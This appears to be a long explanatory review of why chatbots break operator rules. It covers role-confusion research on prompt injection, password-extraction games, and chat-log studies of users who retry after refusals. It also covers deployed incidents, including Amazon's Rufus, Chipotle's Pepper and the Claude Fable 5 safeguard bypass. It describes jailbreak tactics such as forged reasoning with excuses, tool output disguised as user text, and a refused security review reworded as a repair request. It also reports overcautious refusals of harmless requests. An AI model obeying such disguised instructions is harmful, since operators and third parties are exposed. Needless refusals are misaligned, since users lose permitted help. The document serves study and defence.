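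Ye and colleagues exploited this to get answers to harmful requests by adding text that imitated a model's reasoning and included an excuse for complying. Across six OpenAI models, the method succeeded about 60% of the time, while the plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Absurd excuses worked almost as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the excuses on their merits.

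When the researchers rewrote the added text in ordinary language, keeping the argument but removing the resemblance to a model's reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%. On gpt-oss-20b, the average probability that the text was reasoning fell from 79% to 29% after the full rewrite. Among the 626 original and rewritten versions, the success rate ranged from 9% in the group that looked least like reasoning to 90% in the group that looked most like it.

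In a second experiment, the planted command stayed the same and only the text around it changed. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the command looked least like a user's to 70% when it looked most like a user's. This strengthens the case that role confusion causes the failures, since the command itself can't explain the difference. But the surrounding text may also have affected the model in other ways, so editing the activations directly would be a better test.

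The probes may also help explain why models follow rules less reliably in long system prompts. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less it registered as system text, and adding genuine system tags made no difference. If this holds more widely, a restriction near the end of a long prompt may carry less authority than one near the beginning.

### Why a model would learn the wrong cue

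Suppose that in training, nearly every short request has a user tag and nearly every statement of policy has a system tag. A model that infers authority from style will then behave just like one that uses the tags. Training rewards correct replies, so it does little to favor one method over the other. The two models behave differently only when a text's style doesn't match its tag. Because users control the style of their messages, they can change how much authority the model gives a message by rewording it, even though its source is the same.

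Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, reproduced part of this process in a two-layer toy model. Chat software marks the start of each message with a special token that typed text can't produce, so the model could have identified roles reliably by finding the latest such token and reading the role beside it. After training on normal conversations, it relied on the content of messages instead. After further training against misleading content, it relied on message structure, but couldn't distinguish genuine markers from imitations.

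The researchers' tests on larger models partly contradict the claim that style outweighs tags. They asked models whether a passage came from a tool. Imitation formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content. The relative influence of the two cues evidently varies by model, and training a model to resist one kind of imitation gave it little or no protection against the other.

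Malicious instructions in a tool's output were highly effective when they imitated both the content and the formatting of a user's message, including on commercial models. In one set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out malicious instructions 28.6% of the time when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from a tool's output disguised this way. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the disguised instructions about two thirds as often as the user's. The test didn't filter the planted text, but a real application might.

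#### Other causes of failure

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, to measure how much planted instructions looked like system text. A randomly chosen successful attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless text 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma (chance would give 50%). For failed attacks the figures were 63% and 76%, so on Gemma successful attacks looked only slightly more like system text than failed ones did.

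A different measure, which tracks how far the model's attention moves away from the user's original task, separated successful attacks from harmless text better, at 95% and 89%. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. Planted text may gain influence by drawing attention away from the task, without looking like it comes from a more authoritative role.

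Style can't be the whole explanation either, since order and message boundaries alone changed which instruction models followed in experiments by Laddha and colleagues. Qwen 3 models also followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task than when at least one came after it. The researchers suggest that an instruction after the task may read as a correction. This could give some advantage to a user who adds a demand after the main request, at least with Qwen 3 models.

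Misreading roles is an even weaker explanation for the cases from Kariyappa and Suh where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the instructions correctly in its reasoning but still broke the rule.

### Information the model has but may not use

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether a model distinguishes a command it should carry out from the same command in a text it should only summarize. Some versions had quotation marks, and the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training a probe to tell the two roles apart. The probe still ranked a random command above a random piece of data 92% of the time on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation did no better than chance. So these models represent the difference between an instruction and data without depending on formatting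 alone.

Changing this signal affected behavior only at certain depths. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers took pairs of requests that called for different tools and copied the activations' component along the role direction from one request to the other. This never changed the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, although the role was already readable in earlier layers. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether, or where, the model uses that information.

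It can even be unclear what a probe detects. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) trained probes that identified the source of a text almost perfectly in four open models. But in a stricter test on two models, a probe could also perfectly separate two phrasings attributed to the same source, so it may have detected particular words rather than a general idea of where text comes from. The probes of Yu and colleagues may have the same problem, because words such as "execute" and "summarize" indicated each command's role. However, those probes also worked on paraphrases absent from training, so they are less likely to have relied on single words.

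Leong's steering had no effect in any of 1,895 trials. This is weak evidence that the signal is unused, because the score recorded only whether the reply named a tool, which a refusal can also do. In October 2026 Leong also withdrew an earlier interpretation that GPT-4.1-mini seemed to recognize forged claims of authority and obey them anyway. The keyword search behind that interpretation had mostly matched sentences stating that there was no sign of forgery.

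### From planted text to a customer's rewording

The shop's customer is a real user, and most of their rewordings, such as asking politely or giving a reason for needing the program, still sound like a user's rather than the operator's. Role confusion is a more natural explanation for messages that are written like a policy or claim the shop has changed its rules. For role confusion to override the shop's rule, the model would have to treat user text as system text. Ye and colleagues mostly studied text that passed for the model's reasoning or a user's message. Gupta and Tembey measured resemblance to system text, but in documents planted by an attacker.

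Tying the request to a laptop in the catalog instead makes the request seem allowed under the rule, so a chatbot could put the shop's instructions above the customer's and still write the program. None of these probes measures how a model decides what a rule covers.

The comparison of user wordings by Balp-Straffon and colleagues is the closest match to prompt golfing, because the user openly asks for something the system prompt forbids. But the rules concerned format and style, the models were open, and each wording was fixed in advance. The researchers leave open whether the results extend to rules about meaning or safety. The commercial models that mostly kept the operator's rules in IH-Benchmark probably resemble the group in which the system role helps, so a customer's phrasing may affect them less than it affects a small Llama model.

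Outside researchers can't check this with probes, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the activations of their commercial models. The tests by Edelman and colleagues show that those models can mistake one role for another, but not how often this happens when a customer asks again. The 61% success rate doesn't measure that either, because it comes from harmful requests that the models are trained to refuse. A company with access to the activations could send its chatbot one off-topic request in many ordinary wordings and check whether the versions that look most like system text in the activations are the ones that succeed.

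## How people retry after a refusal: games and chat logs

Whether the shop's customer eventually gets the sorting program depends on how often they ask and what they change each time. In the experiments so far, researchers or attacking programs made those choices. We can see how people make them from online games, where players try to make a chatbot break its instructions, and from logs of people using chatbots for their own purposes.

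### Gandalf, a game about a password

In Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, a chatbot's system prompt contains a password and the player tries to extract it. Entering the right password opens the next level, so the game records successes without a judge. More than a million people have played since May 2023.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a randomized version of the game that the company ran in October and November 2024, with about 15,400 players and 280,000 prompts. Each player got one of three OpenAI models at random. The game also gave the chatbot one of three jobs at random: a general assistant, a summarizer of the player's text, or an assistant that could talk only about wizards. Players started with levels A and B, then faced three C levels in random order. Those who beat all three went on to level D.

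These are the results for the general assistant running on GPT-4:

| Level | Defense | Players who got the password | Average prompts they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 89% | 1.4 |
| B | One sentence in the system prompt against revealing the password | 80% | 4.7 |
| C1 | As B, plus a program that blocks messages containing certain words | 57% | 16.4 |
| C2 | As B, plus a second call to the model to check each exchange | 61% | 13.9 |
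| C3 | A long system prompt describing what is forbidden, with examples | 7% | 33.9 |
| D | The long prompt and both checks | 22% | 86.6 |

The percentages are shares of the players who tried each level. Level D has a higher success rate than C3 because only players who had beaten C3 could try D.

Level B is a prompt-level guardrail much like the shop's. Four in five players got past it, using fewer than five prompts on average. The longer prompt at C3 stopped nearly everyone. But players fail a level only by giving up, so these rates depend on their patience as well as on the defense. The averages in the last column exclude players who gave up, so they understate how many prompts a success takes overall.

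Across all three models, 62.4% of those who played against the general assistant beat level B, and 0.7% beat level D. Pfister and colleagues also report that 24.4% passed all three C levels, which conflicts with their other figures. If it were true, players would have beaten at least 2.25 levels on average (0.893 + 0.624 + 3 × 0.244), but the reported averages for the three models range from 1.50 to 1.95. The 24.4% is probably the share who beat at least one C level.

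#### A chatbot with a narrower job

The wizard assistant is the most similar to the shop's chatbot. Its level B prompt barred it from discussing the password and limited it to talking about wizards. At that level, 48% of players succeeded against it on GPT-4, compared with 80% against the general assistant. The shares were 27% and 62% on GPT-4o-mini, and 66% and 79% on GPT-3.5. A topic limit seems to make a secret harder to extract, perhaps because a request for the secret then breaks two rules.

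The advantage disappeared at level C3, where players beat the wizard assistant more often than the general one on all three models (42% against 18% on GPT-3.5, for example). However, players had to pass level B to reach C3, and the wizard assistant's level B was harder, so the players who reached its C3 were probably more skilled. The two assistants' long prompts also differed.

Players reworded their requests by asking for a hint or a single letter, claiming authority or urgency, switching languages, writing in code or requesting a story about the password. Asking for part of the password exploits a gray area, because a hint doesn't strictly reveal the password. The shop's customer does something similar by asking for an outline of the program.

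The chatbot's job affected which rewordings worked. After adjusting for level and model, Pfister and colleagues estimated that telling the chatbot to ignore earlier instructions worked about 50% of the time against the summarizer and 20% against the general assistant. Requests written in code or odd spellings did much worse against the wizard assistant, probably because the model didn't recognize them as being about wizards.

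### How many attempts a success takes

Earlier games mainly recorded which tactics worked. In Tensor Trust, which began in 2023, players wrote prompts to protect their own simulated bank accounts and tried to break into other players' accounts. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) published 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defenses from the game. Players could see attacks on their own accounts and copied the ones that worked. Over nine weeks, the most popular tactic was first a direct request, then a particular role-play, and then a rare word that the model handled badly. The models are long out of date, but people still share wordings, and a customer who finds one online may succeed on the first attempt.

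A later collection of games, Crucible, provides better data on persistence. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges, such as extracting protected information from a model. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

Mulla and colleagues see this as a sign that persistence often works. It does to some extent, but differences in difficulty seem to matter more. The median user made 18 attempts across two challenges, or about nine at each. If every attempt had the average 1.97% chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed about 16% of the time. But the success rate per attempt ranged from 28.14% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. The average is so low partly because over a quarter of all attempts went to the hardest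 challenge, which almost nobody could solve.

Many successes also seem to have come early, since users spent a median of 22 minutes on the challenges they solved and 42 minutes on those they didn't. Even among these volunteers, 41.1% never solved a challenge. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation may not explain the whole difference, because people who write programs for this may also be more skilled or determined.

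#### Competitions with newer models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition with $171,800 in prizes. Over a month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their deployment policies, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Each session could include several attempts, and participants succeeded in 5.7% of direct chat sessions and 27.1% of sessions where they planted instructions in outside data. Direct chat is closer to prompt golfing, though most of the competition's goals were harmful. Common tactics included imitating a system message or the model's own reasoning, as one would expect from the research on role confusion.

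In a Microsoft competition, teams planted instructions in emails that an AI assistant would read. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) counts 370,724 submissions from 224 teams. According to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that beat a level averaged 89 to 506 submissions before their first success, depending on which of three detectors protected the assistant. The standard deviations were larger than these averages, so a few teams must have needed far more attempts than the rest.

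Newer models can resist these attempts much better. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak secrets. Its system prompt contained a few plain rules against leaking them, and nobody succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of success would be below about 0.05% per attempt, with 95% confidence. But participants made only about three attempts each. They also used email, and in IH-Benchmark the same model resisted planted instructions better than users' requests, so it might do worse against people chatting with it directly.

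### Tracing rewordings through chat logs

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes don't label their attempts, and they often start a new chat for each one. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for linking attempts across chats. The study covers 275,635 requests for stories from WildChat, a collection of 4.8 million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

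The researchers first grouped similar prompts. They took the first 300 tokens of each, listed every run of three consecutive tokens, and measured the overlap between two lists, A and B, with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between two prompts is the number of three-token runs they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers linked prompts with a similarity of at least 0.5 and treated each connected set as a group.

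They then sorted each group by time and linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one, this time comparing the full texts. This produced 24,291 "edit trees", whose branches show where a user returned to an earlier version and changed it differently. The median tree has three prompts and the largest has 1,811. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of prompts and agreed with the grouping every time.

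Of the prompts linked to an earlier one, 94.2% were linked to a prompt in a different conversation. A researcher or chatbot operator who reviews logs one conversation at a time would therefore miss most rewording.

#### Resends after a refusal

The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story requests and 1.9% of the others, according to an automated classifier. Some users resubmitted the same text within two hours. These resends made up 17% of sensitive prompts that followed a refusal and 8% of those that followed other replies. Refusals thus roughly doubled the rate of resending, but some users also resend prompts that the model has answered, perhaps to get another version of the story.

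When the average user sent a refused prompt again unchanged, it succeeded about 36% of the time, probably mostly because the model's replies vary by chance. Among users who tried this both in a new conversation and in the same one, it worked 28% of the time in a new conversation but only 7% in the same one, where the earlier refusal probably made another more likely. Differences between people can't explain this gap, because the same users did both, but they may have started new conversations for different requests.

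#### Rewordings that aren't evasion

Most long edit trees don't seem to come from users trying to get past refusals. Among users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, trees for explicit stories were 1.78 times as large, and still 1.54 times as large when the researchers counted only trees without a refusal. These users were mostly exploring variations, though in a chat log someone who changes a character's name 20 times can look much like a prompt golfer.

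Deshmukh and colleagues also found that the first jailbreak prompt in a tree came at the start 83.1% of the time. They suggest that users typically start with a jailbreak rather than turn to one after a refusal. However, their method may exaggerate this pattern. If a user responds to a refusal by putting a long passage in front of the request, the first 300 tokens may no longer match, and the jailbreak appears to start a new tree. For the same reason, the trees can miss the larger rewordings that a determined prompt golfer might try.

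### Whether refused users keep going

Some users who leave after a refusal might have left anyway, because people who make risky requests may tend to send a single message and go, so counting departures doesn't measure the refusal's effect. To account for this, Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses the randomness in models' replies as a natural experiment. When nearly identical requests get different replies by chance, the difference in what users do next reflects the reply. In one case, ten conversations opened with exactly the same request, and the model refused nine times and complied once.

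The study covers 15 models in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a public demonstration site in 2023. It includes only conversations whose first message had some sign of risk according to an automated moderation score. The quantity it estimates is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T = 1 means the model's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message in that conversation after a refusal and 0 if not. Y(0) is defined the same way for a reply that isn't a refusal. So τ is the average effect of a refusal on whether the user sends another message, among conversations where the first reply was a refusal.

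Only one of the two outcomes happens in each conversation, so Kireyev estimates the other from conversations with similar opening text and moderation scores. For Koala-13b, a small open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the adjustment reduced that gap to about 3 points. The method assumes that nothing important outside the measured content influenced both the refusal and the user's next step.

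Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The table shows some of the results from WildChat. Its continuation rates are calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Model | Continued after a refusal | Expected without a refusal | Effect in points (95% interval) |
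|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 17% | 34% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 14% | 28% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 21% | 31% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 10% | 18% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| GPT-4o, extra risky requests | 7% | 10% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32% | 24% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

For the first two models, a refusal roughly halved the share of users who continued. The two GPT-4o rows cover different mixes of requests, so the effect depends partly on who is asking. All the samples except GPT-4o's general traffic were deliberately weighted toward risky requests, so they don't represent ordinary traffic.

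#### What refused users send next

Across the 13 combinations, users continued 3,046 of about 22,200 refused conversations, or 14%. A judge model classified their next messages. Of those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or reworded the request, 20% tried jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats, 10% changed the subject, and 8% complained without trying again. After replies that weren't refusals, only 6.5% of messages used jailbreak tactics.

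Users of GPT-3.5 Turbo were unusually persistent. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, compared with at most 5.5% for any other model. An empty message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check, the model often produced what it had just refused. Users also commonly resent their requests in new conversations. This group had 739 closely matched pairs of opening messages in which one was refused and the other was not. In 455 of these pairs, the two messages were almost word for word the same, and most matched pairs came from a single internet address.

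This persistence probably explains why the estimated effect for GPT-3.5 Turbo is positive. When Kireyev compared only messages from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3. The refusals in this group were usually a short stock sentence, so retrying took almost no time or thought.

### Players and ordinary users

Players know that the chatbot has a secret and that someone has probably extracted it before. In Gandalf, each level's description hints at the defense. Players can try as often as they like, and success earns them points, money or a new level. Ordinary users usually want a particular answer and may not know whether the model would ever give it.

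Crucible users were much more persistent than the users in Kireyev's data. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts. In Kireyev's data, only about 11% of refused conversations continued with another try at the same request. The user repeated or reworded the request in about 7% of refused conversations, used jailbreak tactics in 2%, and sent an empty message in 2%.

Suppose 1,000 of the shop's customers ask for the sorting program and are refused, and each further attempt has an independent 3% chance of success. If 11% of them try once more, about three succeed. If each of them tries 18 more times, about 420 succeed, according to the repeated-attempt formula. A success rate from a game with keen players is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot will break its rules in ordinary use, but it helps an operator judge what a determined customer could do.

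The 11% is probably too low, because Kireyev counts anyone who opens a new chat as having left, and Deshmukh and colleagues show that people often reword their requests in new chats. But their 17% is a share of the prompts that followed a refusal, so it leaves out users who sent nothing more. Neither study gives the share of refused users who ever try again. Both also use data from WildChat, so they are not fully independent, and WildChat's users may be more experimental than a shop's customers.

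The logs also differ from the shop's case in that they cover models from 2023 to mid-2025, and most of the refusals come from the models' training, not from an operator's system prompt. Someone who wants an explicit story may find that other chatbots refuse too, which is a reason to keep trying. The shop's customer has less reason to persist, because any general chatbot can write a sorting program. A student using study mode under a deadline can likewise switch to ordinary ChatGPT, if they think of it.

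The 36% success rate for resends may not apply to operators' rules either. IH-Benchmark's results differed little between runs, which suggests that resending a request unchanged seldom gets past a rule in the system prompt.

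## Incidents in deployed products

Suppose one of the shop's customers posts a genuine screenshot of the chatbot writing a sorting program. The post proves that the chatbot can break its rule, but not how often it does. People rarely post refusals, and nobody outside the shop knows how many customers have tried. The same post could appear whether half of all attempts work or only 0.1% do. Even at 0.1%, if 10,000 people tried once each, about ten would succeed, and a post from any of them could reach millions.

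Screenshots are also easy to fake. Anyone can change the text of a web page in their browser before taking the screenshot, or edit the image afterwards. A company's denial doesn't prove the screenshot is fake, since the company has a reason to play down a failure, and a chatbot that refuses today may have complied last week. Better evidence comes from an independent person who repeats the test, or from the operator's records. Even then, outsiders usually can't read the system prompt, so they have to guess whether an odd answer broke a rule.

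### Customer-service chatbots

The claim about McDonald's has the weakest support of the customer-service claims that went viral in 2026. Posts on several social networks said that the company's support chatbot would debug Python code, so nobody needed to pay for Claude. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof, so they amount to one piece of evidence. Grok then summarized the story on X as fact and cited its 1.6 million views. A person familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. That is a single anonymous source, but there is so little evidence for the exploit that the claim is probably false.

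Sources disagree about whether Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot, answered coding questions. In March 2026 Nishant Hooda, chief executive of Docket, posted on LinkedIn what looked like an example. A Chipotle spokesperson said that the post was Photoshopped and that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't write code. But CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated the post as genuine and reported that Chipotle had since stopped Pepper from holding irrelevant conversations.

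In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* also reported that Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, had written code for curious developers. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers. Another, Rob Dezendorf, used Soltan's findings to connect Pepper to a coding tool and published the result. Chipotle quickly changed its product to block the connection.

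A published program is better evidence than a screenshot because other people can run it, and this one would have been useless if Pepper couldn't write code. But Gizmodo doesn't describe testing it. Even if the program worked, it would show only that Pepper could write code. Hooda's post could still have been fake, so the case is best treated as disputed.

The Pepper incident isn't clearly a case of prompt golfing either. Soltan and Dezendorf bypassed the chat window and didn't need clever wording. None of these accounts describes Pepper refusing a coding question before answering it. If Pepper did write code, its instructions may not have prohibited it.

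#### Amazon's Rufus

The evidence is better for Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, though it supports less than the headlines suggest. Fast Company reports that users got around its shopping instructions between late 2025 and early 2026, some by arguing with it until it dropped its role. On 6 March 2026, someone posted an exchange in which Rufus answered a technical question about robotics.

Reporters then tried it themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*, Rufus explained the differences between two processor designs on the first attempt. That answer may have been within the rules, since, as a reader pointed out below the article, somebody choosing a computer might well ask about processors. When the reporters asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Rufus started to answer and then stopped abruptly, possibly because a separate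 filter was checking the reply as it appeared. Their other attempts failed.

Fast Company's most alarming example is older than the article implies. Amazon's assistant Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but listed places to buy dangerous chemicals. The article dates this to the same recent period, but it matches a test in *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024), published that July, a few months after Amazon introduced the assistant. Dror and Lanyado work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for such systems, but they published pictures of their exchanges.

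Rufus refused Dror and Lanyado's request for a chemical, but when they reworded it to include an item of clothing, Rufus refused the clothing and listed stores for the chemical. Other failures did not depend on wording. Rufus gave instructions for making a weapon the first time they asked. When they requested products for a robbery, it refused in its written reply, but links to suitable products appeared underneath. In that case, the language model seems to have correctly refused while another part of the application supplied the links. Dror and Lanyado attributed some of this behavior to the way Amazon had combined product search with its guardrails.

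Outsiders also can't tell which model wrote an off-topic answer or what instructions that model had received. Reddit users concluded that Rufus, which Amazon renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, ran on Anthropic's Claude. Amazon says Rufus drew on Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom model trained on its catalog. The incidents show that a large company's shopping assistant sometimes answered off-topic requests, but they are poor evidence of how well any particular model prioritizes instructions.

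#### Two older cases

Off-topic answers were already causing trouble in late 2023. A visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its ChatGPT-based sales chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to accept one dollar for a $76,000 Tahoe. In January 2024 a frustrated customer of the parcel company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD switched off the chatbot's AI part. The Chevrolet exchange relied on a direct command to change the chatbot's behavior, as the open challenges in IH-Benchmark do.

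### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented incident involved a much more serious safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that Fable would do some of the work its safeguards were supposed to block.

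Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised the US government on export controls, read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned its output into scripts through several manual steps.

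Amazon told the government about the report on the evening of 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both models, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Willison (2026) had a program send Fable a greeting every minute, and the last reply came just before 10 p.m. Eastern time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July.

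#### A bypassed safeguard

The government saw the report as proof that a safeguard had failed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had given the company 90 minutes to remove the models, without giving details of the threat.

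Anthropic's account supports part of the government's reading. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company agrees that the researchers got around its safeguards and reached a behavior the safeguards were set to block. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. An official told Axios that the administration was treating Fable differently from other companies' models because only Mythos had reached a level the administration considered a national security threat. Fable was the same model as Mythos with a safeguard added, so a failure on easy tasks might be a warning about harder ones.

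The report didn't demonstrate that second step. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. So the new wording got past a refusal but gave the researchers nothing they couldn't easily have got elsewhere.

#### A legitimate request

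Moussouris denied that there had been a bypass. She thought the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. Programmers need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing software.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they also said Fable's guardrails were so oversensitive that security workers had joked about them on launch day. The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems, because most signatories were relying on descriptions of the report from Moussouris and Anthropic. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't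 paying her.

On the available evidence, both sides seem partly right. The researchers did get past a safeguard, but what they got was routine. Anthropic's explanation is that it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin for Fable larger than for any earlier model. A user can therefore get a blocked request through without coming near the behavior the safeguard is meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the withdrawal, called the finding narrow and objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new model releases.

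#### Two descriptions of the same work

Fable's safeguards combined Anthropic's training with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and can block them. These safeguards were not part of an operator's system prompt, so removing the prompt would not have affected them. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether models put operators above users, but it clearly shows why rewording is hard to defend against.

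A model has to find a security flaw before it can repair it. To test the repair, it needs a script that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new code. Moussouris wrote that the researchers ended up with scripts that test the patches, while Anthropic referred to code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited. They may well have been describing the same thing. Repairing a flaw and reviewing code for security involve much of the same work, and a user can honestly request either.

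Better recognition can help a model catch a forbidden request in disguise, but here the request to repair code may be exactly what it appears to be. Whether the repair helps a defender or an attacker depends on who owns the code and what they do next, and the request doesn't include that information. Defenders' and attackers' requests look almost the same, so the developer can do little to help the model tell them apart and mostly has to choose a threshold for refusing.

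Anthropic seems to have moved that threshold by training a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and someone who found it blocked would probably try another.

The shop has a milder version of the same problem. A customer who wants to compare laptops might ask for a small script that sorts the catalog by price. The request is about the shop's products, but the answer is a program. The operator can allow or forbid this, but a rule to discuss only the shop's products leaves it unclear whether the chatbot should write the script.

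### Comparing the harms

Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks after the Fable case, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria. Here they are applied informally to the shop's chatbot and to the Amazon report:

| Criterion | The shop's sorting program | The Fable 5 report |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gains beyond existing tools | Nothing, since any general chatbot can write it | Very little, by Anthropic's tests |
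| How many tasks the technique works for | Possibly many, if the chatbot drops its role entirely | Few, as far as the report showed |
| How little effort it takes | A few messages | One rewording, then several manual steps |
| How easily others can find the technique | Easily, once somebody posts it | Easily, after the press coverage |

The scale measures what an attacker gains, which suits cyberattacks. It would put nearly all prompt golfing near the bottom. But an operator can lose money or trust even when the user gains nothing new.

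#### Free use of a paid model

One customer's sorting program costs the shop very little. If each reply costs one cent, 20 attempts cost 20 cents. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) argues that companies may do best to ignore such customers, because every countermeasure has drawbacks. Its example is a restaurant chatbot that receives a long message about the dietary needs of a party of 12. A strict limit on the length of replies would save money on unrelated coding questions, but it would also keep that party from getting a full answer.

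At one cent per reply, a program that sends a million requests costs the operator $10,000. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) warns of "denial of wallet" attacks, which flood a pay-as-you-go service with requests to run up the bill. Vercel, a web hosting company, recorded a spike in traffic to its own documentation chatbot on 12 April 2026. Vercel notes that people who take computing this way can resell it at 5% to 10% of the normal price and still profit, since it costs them nothing. At this scale, the operator's problem is the volume of traffic, and the wording of any one request hardly matters.

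Lawyers interviewed by Gizmodo thought that using a public chatbot for something off-topic was unlikely to be a federal crime. One compared it to taking too many free samples at a supermarket. Another saw more risk in Dezendorf's case, because he had published instructions for using other companies' chatbots in the same way.

#### Embarrassment and promises

CX Foundation called the Chipotle case a minor embarrassment but said such failures become serious when they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice. That seems a sensible dividing line. A company can also be embarrassed without a real failure, as McDonald's was, so even a chatbot that never broke a rule wouldn't fully protect its operator.

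A false promise can cost the operator more. In a Canadian case decided in early 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer about a partial refund that the airline didn't offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The customer had asked in good faith and relied on the answer. Someone who steered a chatbot into offering a car for one dollar would probably have a much harder time claiming to have believed the offer. Ordinary errors may therefore expose an operator to more liability for false promises than prompt golfing does.

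#### Dangerous content

Unlike the other harms, dangerous content can hurt people who have nothing to do with the chatbot or its operator. Limiting a shop's chatbot to the shop's own products gives some extra protection, but the main safeguards are the developer's training and filters, which developers also have to patch one wording at a time. In June 2026 OpenAI added safeguards after the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualized and violent images. According to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, small further changes to the prompt got past the new safeguards too.

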